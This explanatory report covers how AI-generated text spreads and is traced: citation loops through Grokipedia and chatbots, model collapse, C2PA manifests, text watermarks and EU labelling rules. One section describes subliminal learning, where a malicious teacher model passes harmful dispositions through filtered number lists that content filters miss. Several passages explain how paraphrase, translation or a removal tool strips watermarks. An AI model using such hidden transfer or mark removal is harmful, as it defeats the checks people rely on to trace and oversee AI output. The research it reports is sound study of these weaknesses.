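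The chatbot Grok writes the articles in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that these articles cite Grok's own account on the social network X 232 times and link to about 1,050 conversations with Grok that users had shared. The paper calls this "LLM auto-citogenesis", after "citogenesis", a joke name for what happens when a journalist repeats a false claim from Wikipedia and Wikipedia then cites the journalist. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that a *Guardian* test found material from the encyclopedia in ChatGPT's answers, and that Claude has drawn on it too. A user's chat with Grok can therefore become a source for Grokipedia, which can become a source for ChatGPT. Each step has documented examples, but nobody has yet followed one false sentence through all of them.

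The third case shows how such a chain could begin with an invented expert. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote in a post republished by Techdirt that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. After the EFF tried to contact the site, it published another article quoting a nonexistent EFF executive director. The EFF suspects that AI wrote the quotations but has not proved it, and it does not report any AI assistant repeating them. A search for the EFF's views on police cameras could now find one of these quotations, and the EFF has no way to take it down.

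People can start such loops on purpose, as in the bixonimania hoax. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that publish AI-written lists of the best products and rank their own first. Governments also try to plant false stories. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard, based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

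### Do corrections reach AI systems?

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and fake pictures before and after it published its own articles on them. Its results, from August 2026, list 33 major errors from before publication and 6 from after. An entry can cover several models. Five of the six later entries repeat an earlier mistake. For four of those, the lists allow a comparison model by model:

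| False claim | Wrong before the article | Wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated image of Earth came from the Artemis II Moon mission | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Film of a march in September 2025 showed one in May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was real | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
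| An AI-generated video of a protest over living costs was real | Grok | Grok |

Five of the twelve wrong answers in the middle column were still wrong afterwards. In the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake from the other four and kept calling real footage of a market fire AI-generated. The sixth entry was a new error, with Grok denying that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York.

The fall from 33 entries to 6 suggests that corrections often reach chatbots, but it can't show how often they caused the improvement. Other outlets may have debunked the same pictures in the meantime, and a model can give different answers to the same question. Separating these effects would require a comparison with similar claims that nobody had corrected. Many of the questions also concerned pictures and videos, which a model may judge directly without searching for an article about them.

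A correction can only help if the assistant searches, finds the correction and gives it more weight than the copies of the false claim. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, 8.8% of all answers and 11.6% of answers to health questions cited no source. Those answers probably came from the model's training, so a recent correction would not have changed them. In the water case, the agency could change its briefing to 1.5 within an hour, but the news site's article and the neighbourhood post would still contain 15. An assistant that counts pages would then find two with the wrong figure and one with the right one.

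### Why models trained on their own output lose rare cases

A model trained on AI text learns from a sample of what an earlier model could have written. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later version on the output of the one before. The texts grew less varied and then stopped making sense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this model collapse and found that rare material disappeared first.

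Druck and Smith give two causes. A finite sample never matches the distribution it comes from exactly, and a model may not fit the sample exactly either. The first cause is enough by itself. Suppose one of 100 texts about a drug mentions a rare side effect. A perfect learner trained on them learns to mention it 1% of the time and writes 100 new texts. The chance that none of these mentions the side effect is 0.99^100, or 37%, and in that case the next model has no example of it to learn from and cannot write about it. If two of the new texts mention it, the next model will mention it in 2% of its texts, and that share can shift again in the next round.

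| Generations | Chance that the side effect has vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

The average number of mentions across runs stays at one, so after ten generations the 16% of runs in which the side effect survives have about six mentions per 100 texts. This makes a rare problem look fairly common. The process is the same for true and false statements, so a wrong figure in one text out of 100 is also likely to vanish but has some chance of becoming several times more common. Druck and Smith saw a similar pattern in retrieval, where every streamer or game ended up in either all the answers or none.

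### Does real data prevent it?

In the example, each generation learns only from the output of the one before. In practice, people keep writing, and the old human text still exists. If 50 of the 100 texts in each generation are new human ones, any one human batch has a 60.5% chance of omitting the side effect, but the next batch can reintroduce it. The chance that ten human batches in a row omit it is under 1%.

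Keeping the old texts also helps, even if no new human text arrives. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding the AI text to everything collected so far. If the texts in the drug example accumulate, the first batch of AI text makes up half of the pile when it is added, the second a third, and the third a quarter. Each batch's random error counts only in proportion to its share, so the squared errors add up as 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never exceeds 0.645. With replacement, each batch counts in full, and the sum grows by roughly one per generation. After ten generations, the side effect's share of the texts typically misses the true 1% by about 3 percentage points with replacement and about 0.7 points with accumulation. Accumulation also keeps the original text that mentions the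 side effect in the pile.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of the same kind for a simple statistical model. In their experiments with generators of text, images and molecules, errors kept growing when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, and levelled off when it was added to the earlier data. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

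*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is often cited on the other side. It proves, again for a simplified statistical model, that a fixed share of AI text as small as 1% can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether adding more data of the same mixture continues to help. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, counted eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that developers do not create.

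By late 2026 the evidence favours that view on the general quality of models. AI text now makes up about 24% of the crawlable web, and Visokay and colleagues put the recent growth in its share at 8.1 percentage points a year, yet newer models have continued to improve. Developers also deliberately train models on trillions of tokens of AI text, but they choose and filter that text and often base it on human sources, as with the models trained on rewritten Wikipedia passages. AI text on the web has not been selected this way, although developers can favour well-linked sites, where it is rarest, and marks in the text may one day help them filter the rest.

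It is still unclear whether rare material is becoming scarcer in ways that average scores would not reveal. A benchmark of common questions would not detect the loss of a drug's rare side effect, and a model whose training data never mentioned that side effect could still write a fluent and mostly correct page about the drug.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filters can remove text that is wrong or badly written, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through text with no visible connection to it. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time,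 up from 12% before training.

A harmful trait passed on in the same way. The teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Although the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, the student gave malicious answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from harmless teachers. Traits also passed from teacher to student through code and written solutions to math problems.

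The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights, or nearly so. Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no such effect on a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the shared starting weights are θ and the teacher's trait came from a small change d, so its weights are θ + d. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. Training the student to imitate the teacher on that input moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is dᵀJᵀJd, which equals the squared length of Jd and so can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher's change or leaves it where it is. If the student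 starts from other weights, its J is different and this result is no longer guaranteed.

This limits the risk from the open web, where a crawler collects text from many models, much of it edited by people. The effect also needs training, since putting the teacher's number lists into a model's input did not change its preferences. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found the effect fragile even under favorable conditions, since rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. The experiments transferred preferences and general dispositions, so they are not evidence that a specific false fact, such as the town's lead level, would be passed on this way.

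The risk is greatest when a developer trains a new model on text from an older one with the same starting weights. A filter that checks each text for errors or offensive content would pass the number lists, because they contain neither. Knowing which model wrote the training text may be more useful to such a developer than inspecting the text.

### Tracing and removing an error

If the assistant retrieved the 15 from the news site, its citation leads to the article, and someone can trace the error from there. The news site can correct the page, and the search company can exclude the page until it is corrected. The next answer may then be right without any change to the model. Someone still has to find the copies, such as the neighbourhood post, and Full Fact's lists show that some models keep repeating a claim after a correction has appeared.

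Once a model has learned the 15 in training, no citation leads back to the page. A developer who knows the page can leave it out of the next model's training data, but that doesn't correct the models already in use. Unlearning methods try to remove particular facts from a trained model. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested several in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* When they retrained the treated models on some of the removed facts, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other removed facts, so most of the information had still been there.

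Overriding an absorbed error by placing the right document in the model's input is usually easier than removing it. The assistant could retrieve laboratory report 212 and answer 1.5 whatever its weights contain, but only when it searches. People who run a downloaded open model without a search tool will keep getting the old figure until they replace the model.

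## Can a text carry a record of where it came from?

The note "machine summary of laboratory report 212" would lead any reader of the water briefing back to the correct figure of 1.5, as long as the note stayed with the figure. But the next tool can drop the note, so engineers have looked for machine-readable marks of a text's origin that copying doesn't easily remove. A signed record accompanies the text and can name the tool, the date and the source files. A watermark is a pattern in the words, and the usual kind shows only that a particular company's model probably chose them.

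### What a signed record contains

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body hosted by the Linux Foundation. In its technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the basic unit is the manifest, a signed statement that software can read. If the briefing company's software attached one to the water briefing, it would proceed roughly as follows:

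1. It computes a hash of the text, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes.
2. It writes assertions, which are labelled statements about the text. One records that an AI model created it, another holds the hash, and others list the ingredients, meaning the files that went into it.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with the company's private key. A certificate links that key to the company.
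4. It bundles the assertions, the claim and the signature into the manifest.

To check the briefing, a program recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest and verifies the signature. Even correcting the 15 to 1.5 after signing makes the check fail, so the agency would have to sign the corrected version with a new manifest that names the old version as its parent.

C2PA's ingredient records could preserve the chain of sources that the resident can't see. In its guidance for developers, C2PA distinguishes between a file that someone opened and edited, a file included as a component, and information given to an AI model as input. The laboratory report would be an input to the summary, and the summary an input to the briefing. Each ingredient can have its own manifest, so a reader could follow the links from the briefing back to report 212. This works only if every tool in the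 chain reads the previous manifest and writes a new one.

The signatures also have weaknesses. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and found that an attacker can replace the timestamp without detection. They also found that approved checking programs sometimes disagree. After Nikon revoked the certificate of a camera that had been used to sign an AI-generated image, one checker still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. These examples are all images, but signed text relies on the same certificates and timestamps, so an agency that must keep its briefings for years could end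 up with records that no longer verify.

### Attaching a manifest to text

An image file has room for metadata, but a plain text file contains only characters. C2PA extended manifests to plain text in version 2.3 of its standard, published in January 2026. Version 2.4 followed in April and defines three methods. Encypher's software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, implements them.

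A web page's header either contains the manifest or links to a separate file that holds it. In structured text such as source code or a settings file, the author puts the manifest or its web address between two marker lines inside a comment, which the computer ignores.

For plain text, the software writes the manifest at the end in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors. A selector normally follows a visible character and determines how it looks, such as whether a heart appears as a black symbol or a red emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte of the manifest. A 3,000-byte manifest adds 3,000 invisible characters, more than the number of visible characters in a 400-word briefing.

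To verify such a text, a program removes the invisible part and computes the hash of what remains. It first converts the text to a standard form, because an "é" can be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and copying the text may change one form to the other. According to the documentation of another library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible.

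Unicode experts Constable and Hadley (2026) objected in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper of 13 January for the committee that maintains the standard. They argued that the characters are valid but that C2PA uses them in a way the standard does not allow. Unicode specifies which combinations of characters and selectors have a meaning, and a long run of selectors that encodes a file is not among them. They also noted that when the committee considered an earlier proposal for invisible characters that would declare AI use, it generally agreed that such information belongs in a layer above the text, such as the markup of a web page. Control characters can disrupt searching and display, and Unicode had already abandoned several similar attempts, including invisible language tags.

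Constable and Hadley conceded that this last argument is weaker against C2PA, whose design places the manifest where it is unlikely to disrupt search or display. They still objected that the method doesn't conform to the standard, which matters in practice because software that follows the standard has no reason to preserve characters used against its rules. They made no formal proposal. Europe's rules have since reduced the pressure to use the method. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the EU code of practice on marking AI content exempts free-form text from signed metadata and asks for a watermark instead, except in texts under 200 tokens.

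### How a watermark works

A watermark influences the random draw a model uses to pick each token. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe a 2023 method that divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at every step. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine the division, so a token can be green in one place and red in another. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before the draw. The model can still pick a red token when it is clearly the best one, but over a long text it picks more green tokens than chance would produce.

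A detector that holds the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens, G of them green, and the green list always contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the test is

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the γT expected in an unmarked text, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, an unmarked text should have about 50 green tokens, give or take six. A text with 100 has a z of 8.2, and fewer than one in a trillion unmarked texts would score that high. If another model rewrites the text and only 55 tokens are green, z is 0.8, and more than one in five unmarked texts would score as high. To limit false alarms to 1% of unmarked texts, a detector needs a threshold of about z = 2.3, or 65 green tokens.

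Because z grows with the square root of the length, longer texts are easier to recognise. Suppose the assistant tells the resident in 12 tokens that lead is at 15 micrograms and above the limit. If half of those tokens are green, z is only 2.0, and about 5% of unmarked sentences of that length would score at least as high, so the sentence that matters most to the resident is too short to test.

### SynthID-Text

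The green-list method slightly changes the probabilities from which the model draws. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this by changing only the source of randomness. Suppose the model is completing "The weather today was cold and…", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), and gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. The software draws two candidates from these probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine each word's g-value, which here is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The software picks the candidate with the higher g-value, or picks at random if they tie.

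Both candidates are "overcast" in 36% of draws and "grey" in 16%. In the other 48% they differ, and each word wins half the time, averaged over all possible keys. "Overcast" therefore appears in 36% + 24% = 60% of cases, as before. But when the candidates differ, there is a 75% chance that at least one has a g-value of 1, so the average g-value of all winners rises from 0.5 to 0.62. The detector recomputes the g-values of all the words in a text and checks whether their average is unusually high. SynthID-Text repeats the contest over several rounds, and more rounds make the mark stronger.

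By the same arithmetic, some text can barely hold a mark. If the model gives one word a probability of 99%, the two candidates almost always match, so the average g-value is 0.505. In Anthropic's example, only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and a lead figure copied from a report leaves the model no more choice.

In their September 2026 evaluation, Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated an answer with the watermark, one without it from the same random starting point, and one without it from a different starting point. They included the last answer to measure how much two ordinary runs differ. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts per problem.

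| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in how predictable the prose is to another model | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Marked answer preferred by a model judge (50% means no difference) | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs that pass their tests, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that pass their tests, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
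| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Chance that a marked program scores above an unmarked one | 55% | 57% |

On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random starting point did. On code, it made no measurable difference to Gemma, but the share of problems Llama solved fell by 3.1 percentage points. Nemecek and colleagues describe this loss as at most three points. However, their confidence interval extends slightly past five points, the limit they set in advance for treating the two versions as equivalent, so the loss could be larger than they suggest.

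The detection threshold flags 1% of unmarked texts. Fewer than half of the marked 200-token passages reached it, and detection in code was close to a coin flip. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the mark, so no detector could have told them apart. Many hand-offs in a pipeline consist of code, figures or short data fields, where a watermark is hardest to find.

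The systems that companies sell may perform better. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, was detectable in about 80% of 200-token passages at the same 1% target for false alarms. That is OpenAI's own figure for a different method, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector instead of the trained one that Google also publishes. Outsiders can't determine whether the commercial systems are better, because no company has released matched outputs with and without its watermark or a detector that gives the public a score.

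### How editing erases a watermark

Changing a quarter of the words can cause a drop as steep as the fall to 17% in Rijo's headline, because the detector also needs the words before each one to be intact. Those preceding words helped determine which words the key favoured. Suppose the detector looks at each token together with the four before it. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, all five are intact in only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of positions. In the green-list example, the 200-token text would then have about 62 green tokens instead of 100, and z would fall from 8.2 to 2.0, below the threshold.

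If the lists depended on just one preceding token, 56% of positions would survive the same edit and z would be 4.6. A method that fixes one green list for all texts would resist editing even better, but Nemecek and colleagues note that an outsider could reconstruct the list more easily. How well a watermark survives editing therefore depends partly on design choices, and companies don't publish their settings.

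Anthropic expects light editing to leave Claude's watermark partly intact and a complete rewrite to remove it. Published research broadly supports this, although a long rewritten text can keep enough of the original wording to test positive. Someone who wants to remove a watermark can have another model paraphrase the text. Within a week of Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, more than ten thousand users of the programming site GitHub had starred a tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

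### One briefing on its way through the web

Suppose the model that wrote the water briefing watermarks its text as in the green-list example, and the agency publishes the 200-token briefing on a web page with a manifest.

If a resident copies the whole text into an email, the watermark goes with it, because it consists of the words. A manifest in the page's header is lost, because the browser doesn't copy the header. A manifest in invisible characters could survive the copying, which is why C2PA chose them, but this is inferred from the design, and any program along the way that removes unusual characters would delete the record. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely strip metadata, so it suggests also storing a copy of the manifest in a searchable archive. A program could then find the copy through a fingerprint computed from the content or an identifier hidden in a watermark. SynthID-Text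 in its published form could not provide that identifier, because its watermark is only a pattern that is present or absent, but other methods can embed a short message.

A journalist then quotes half of the briefing, 100 tokens, in a 1,000-token article that is otherwise her own work. Tested by itself, the quotation has 50 green tokens and a z of 5.8. The whole article has 275 green tokens where 250 would be expected, and its z is 1.8, so a detector that scores only the full page would miss the quotation. Testing every paragraph separately would find it but would also create more chances for false alarms. The manifest cannot verify the quotation either, because its hash covers the entire briefing. The check would report a mismatch even if she copied the invisible characters along with the last paragraph.

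Translation removes the original watermark because the detector looks for a pattern in words that are no longer there. Nemecek and colleagues cite experiments that confirm this. OpenAI found the same weakness in a watermark it built but did not release. The Decoder (2024) reported that the company's detector coped with paraphrasing but struggled with translation and with rewriting by another model, and that OpenAI called getting around it "trivial".

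A model that translates a text may add its own watermark. A translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word. If an official writes a briefing in Dutch and Claude translates it into English, the English version will test as Claude's. A briefing that Claude writes and a person translates will probably show no watermark.

Proofreading falls in between. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy their own drafts could stamp them with an AI signature. Two days later, Anthropic explained that a draft with only its grammar corrected contains too few of Claude's words for the mark to register reliably. Both can be right, depending on how much Claude rewrites, and nobody outside the company has measured how often proofread drafts end up marked.

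Finally, the news site has another company's model summarise the briefing. The second model chose the summary's words, so the summary has the second company's watermark and little or nothing of the first company's. A test with the first company's key would probably give a z near 0, as it would for any unrelated text. The watermark therefore identifies only the last model to write the text. If both steps had used Claude, the test would be positive but could not show whether Claude had written the text once or rewritten it five times.

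A manifest could do better here, because the news site's software could list the briefing as an input and sign a new record. But this step is optional, and the model's output doesn't automatically include the old manifest. Nemecek and colleagues consider it an open question how to check texts that have passed through several companies' models, since each company has its own keys and there is no common way to query their detectors. They also point out that the manifest and the watermark can contradict each other after an edit. If an editor revises a few sentences of the summary and signs it as human work, the manifest will name a person while the watermark still points to a model.

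### What the marks leave out

If every step had preserved its mark and every signature were valid, the resident would know that the briefing company's software wrote the text, that the agency published it and that it drew on a summary of report 212. But the lead figure would still be 15. Golaszewski and colleagues distinguish the history of a file from the truth of what it shows, and they complain that advocates of C2PA have sometimes blurred the difference. The companies' watermarks show even less. Sharma (2026) reports in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that OpenAI's detector cannot determine who created a text, how much a person contributed or whether it is accurate.

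A watermark also doesn't reveal the change that matters most in the water case. If the agency corrects 15 to 1.5, it changes only one or two tokens out of 200 and the watermark survives, so the correct and incorrect briefings give the same test result. The signed record at least shows that somebody changed the text, though not which version is right.

A watermark also can't show whether anybody checked the text. C2PA lets organisations define their own assertions, so a manifest could include "reviewed by the official for water quality" with a date. The signature would prove that the agency made this statement, but not that the official had opened the laboratory report. In the story, the official signed the briefing without opening the report.

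An ingredient list names a text's source files, which is too coarse to trace an error in a single sentence. A weekly briefing might draw on forty laboratory reports, three weather bulletins and a budget. Listing them all would be accurate but of little help to someone who wants to know where the figure 15 came from.

Even for the question a watermark can answer, the results need careful interpretation when people test many texts. Suppose a company's detector finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. An office tests 10,000 letters, of which 200 came from that company's model. The detector flags 160 of those and 98 of the other letters, so 38% of the flagged letters are false alarms. OpenAI gave this as one reason for holding back its earlier watermark. A person whose letter is among the 98 has little recourse, because the company that made the detector also sets its threshold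 and decides who may use it.

### Recording the source of each claim

To trace the 15, a reader needs a record attached to the claim rather than to the document. For the lead figure, the summariser company's software could store something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Lead is 15 micrograms per litre |
| Source | Laboratory report 212, table of results |
| Words copied from the source | "Lead 1.5 µg/l" |
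| Written by | Summariser, with model version and time |
| Checked by | Nobody yet |

A program can search report 212 for the copied words, confirm that they are there and detect that 1.5 and 15 differ, without any judgement about chemistry. If the model has invented the quotation, the search fails, which is also informative. The briefing's next statement, that the water exceeds the limit, would get its own entry, with the lead figure and the legal limit as its sources. When somebody corrects the figure, the software can flag for review every statement that depends on it, which is not possible with a document-level mark.

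The idea of recording where information came from is older than chatbots. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, adopted a general format called PROV. It links a piece of data to the data it was derived from, the process that produced it and the person or organisation responsible. Some life scientists publish "nanopublications", which pair a single assertion with its provenance. A model can now fill in such records while it writes, with little human effort. A developer could also place such a record in a C2PA assertion, so that the signature would protect it from later changes.

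Even with this approach, a copied passage may be genuine but not support the claim, for instance if it gives the lead level for a different town. A reader or another model has to check for this. The record covers only what the text contains, so if a briefing omits that all the samples came from one school, the record has no entry for that fact. Records also lengthen each hand-off, and a stage that condenses text is likely to condense them too, unless the software stores them separately and reinserts them, as Saha's did with the ten facts.

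Once text leaves the pipeline, its records survive only if whoever copies it keeps them. Links and footnotes are the familiar way to show where each claim came from, and anyone can delete them. Chatbots that search the web cite pages beside individual statements, but a citation leads back only one step, to the news site's article and not to the laboratory. Several of the search tools that Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar tested in 2025 also invented links, so a program should check that the cited page exists and contains the claim before anyone relies on it.

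### How much text has a mark

Watermarks for chatbot text became common only in the second half of 2026. Google had used its SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini since 2024. That year it reported that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally in a comparison of nearly 20 million live responses. Most other companies followed when the EU's marking rules took effect in August 2026. By then about 190 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the code of practice, though a signature does not show that a company's products already mark their text.

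Anthropic has published the most about which of its models watermark text. By early December 2026, *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermarks apply worldwide, and users can't switch them off. Six of the older models may not mark their text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness in word choice.

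OpenAI has been more cautious. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Developers elsewhere can turn on the watermark for some models, but text that ChatGPT writes for a user in Brazil or the United States may have no mark.

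Signed records are established for images but much rarer for text. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reported in August that AI companies had converged on C2PA for images, audio and video. Anthropic attaches C2PA records to supported files that Claude generates, such as PNG and JPEG images, and relies on the watermark for text. Adobe is an exception. Its *Generative AI content transparency* announced automatic C2PA metadata for AI-generated text as well as images, starting in August 2026.

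Few people can test for any of these text marks. OpenAI initially limited its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic opened its own to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that must verify their own output. The resident in the water case could not check the assistant's answer with either detector, though a fact-checker might do it for them.

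Much AI text will remain unmarked. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages already contained AI text in August 2026, when most companies were only starting to add marks. Software adds a watermark as the model chooses its words, so anyone who runs a downloaded open model can skip that step.

The absence of a mark is weak evidence that a person wrote a page. Suppose 24% of pages are AI text, half of those have a mark that the detector can test for, and the detector finds 80% of those marks and wrongly flags 1% of human pages. It would then flag 40% of the AI pages, and about 16% of the pages it does not flag would still be AI text. A clean result would lower a reader's estimate that a page is AI text only from 24% to 16%, and it would not show whether the page's main figure was right.

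## Who must label AI text, and does the duty pass to later users?

Many companies began to watermark chatbot text in 2026 because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The article's duties fall on whoever supplies or uses an AI system and do not pass along with copies of the text. A person who only reposts the text therefore usually has no duties, but putting it through a second AI system can create a second set.

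In EU law, the provider is the party that develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the party that uses the system in its work. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, and must give people a way to detect the mark. Under Article 50(4), deployers who publish AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must tell readers that AI wrote or altered it. They can leave out this label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

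In the water case, the summariser, briefing and search companies are providers, while the agency and the news site are deployers. The official is not a separate deployer, because employees who follow their employer's instructions do not count as deployers. A company that supplies only a model has no duty under Article 50. If the briefing company rents its model, it can rely on the model maker's watermark, but it must still make sure its tool's output is marked.

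Two documents explain how to apply the article. Independent experts drafted the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 10 June. On 20 July the European Commission added its own explanation, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

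Both duties began on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking. The package entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that deployers got no such delay, so the agency had to label its briefings from August even if its tool did not yet mark anything. Nobody has to label text published before August. But a briefing that a model wrote in July needed a label if the agency published it unreviewed in September.

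### Which texts need a mark

The Code asks for signed metadata (such as a C2PA manifest), a watermark, or both, depending on the kind of text. It distinguishes text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or Word document, from free-form text, which is only a string of characters, such as a chat reply.

| Text | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| In a file, 200 tokens or more | Yes | Yes |
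| In a file, under 200 tokens | Yes | No |
| Free-form, 200 tokens or more | No | Yes |
| Free-form, under 200 tokens | No | No |

An assistant can therefore tell the resident in 12 tokens that the lead level is above the limit without marking the reply. Article 50(1) separately requires the provider to make clear that the resident is talking to an AI, but that notice isn't carried over when the resident pastes the sentence into an email.

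It's less clear which row applies to a web page. Bontcheva and colleagues classify text inside an HTML file as text in a container, and text shown on a website as free-form text. If the briefing tool exports a finished web page, its provider presumably has to sign it, but a watermark is enough if the tool writes text that a clerk pastes into the agency's website.

They chose 200 tokens as the shortest length at which current methods work with at least basic reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Bontcheva has also defended the limit, roughly 150 words, arguing that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts. The simple detector that Nemecek and colleagues used already missed most marked passages of that length, so a lower threshold would need better methods.

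The European Commission also excludes several kinds of output common in pipelines. Source code, code comments and configuration files in formats such as JSON need no mark. The duty doesn't apply to short strings of numbers or letters, or to systems that extract and structure data for internal analysis without summarising it. It also doesn't apply to messages that one machine sends to another for automatic processing, provided that no person sees them.

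If the summary in the water case goes straight to the briefing tool and nobody reads it, the summariser company doesn't have to mark it. If an official can open the summary in the agency's files, that exclusion probably doesn't apply. But the company has to decide whether to add a watermark before it knows who will open the file. A cautious company would mark everything, but one that wanted to save effort could describe its tool as purely machine-to-machine.

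These exclusions follow from the Commission's stated purpose for the rule, which is to help people recognise AI content and avoid deception. The rule was not meant to help developers trace errors through a pipeline, and it doesn't help them do so in most hand-offs.

The guidelines require a mark on AI summaries and on paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning, but not on AI translations, which they class as minor alterations. Translation also removes the original watermark, so a briefing that one model writes in Dutch and another translates into English can lawfully end up unmarked. The second model may still add its own mark, as Claude does. The Code commits providers to making their marks withstand translation, but only as far as technically feasible.

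### What happens to marks on the input

Suppose the summariser company delivers its summary as a signed PDF, and the briefing tool reads the file and writes a new text. Under the Code, the briefing company promises its best efforts to keep the metadata marks on content its system takes as input and transforms into an output, and not to remove or alter them intentionally.

The promise applies only where keeping the marks is technically feasible and the system can recognise them under an open standard. A provider may replace metadata in good faith to keep it accurate after processing, and is not responsible for marks that third parties added. The promise also covers only metadata, so it doesn't help with watermarks or with free-form text, which has no metadata to keep.

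Bontcheva and colleagues do not explain what it means to retain a file's mark in a text that a model writes from scratch. An edited photograph can keep its old provenance record in the file. A briefing drawn from forty summaries could list each one as an ingredient in a new manifest, but the European Commission says that providers need not keep a full provenance chain. A briefing company could therefore mark its output as AI-generated, drop all forty records and have a good argument that it has complied.

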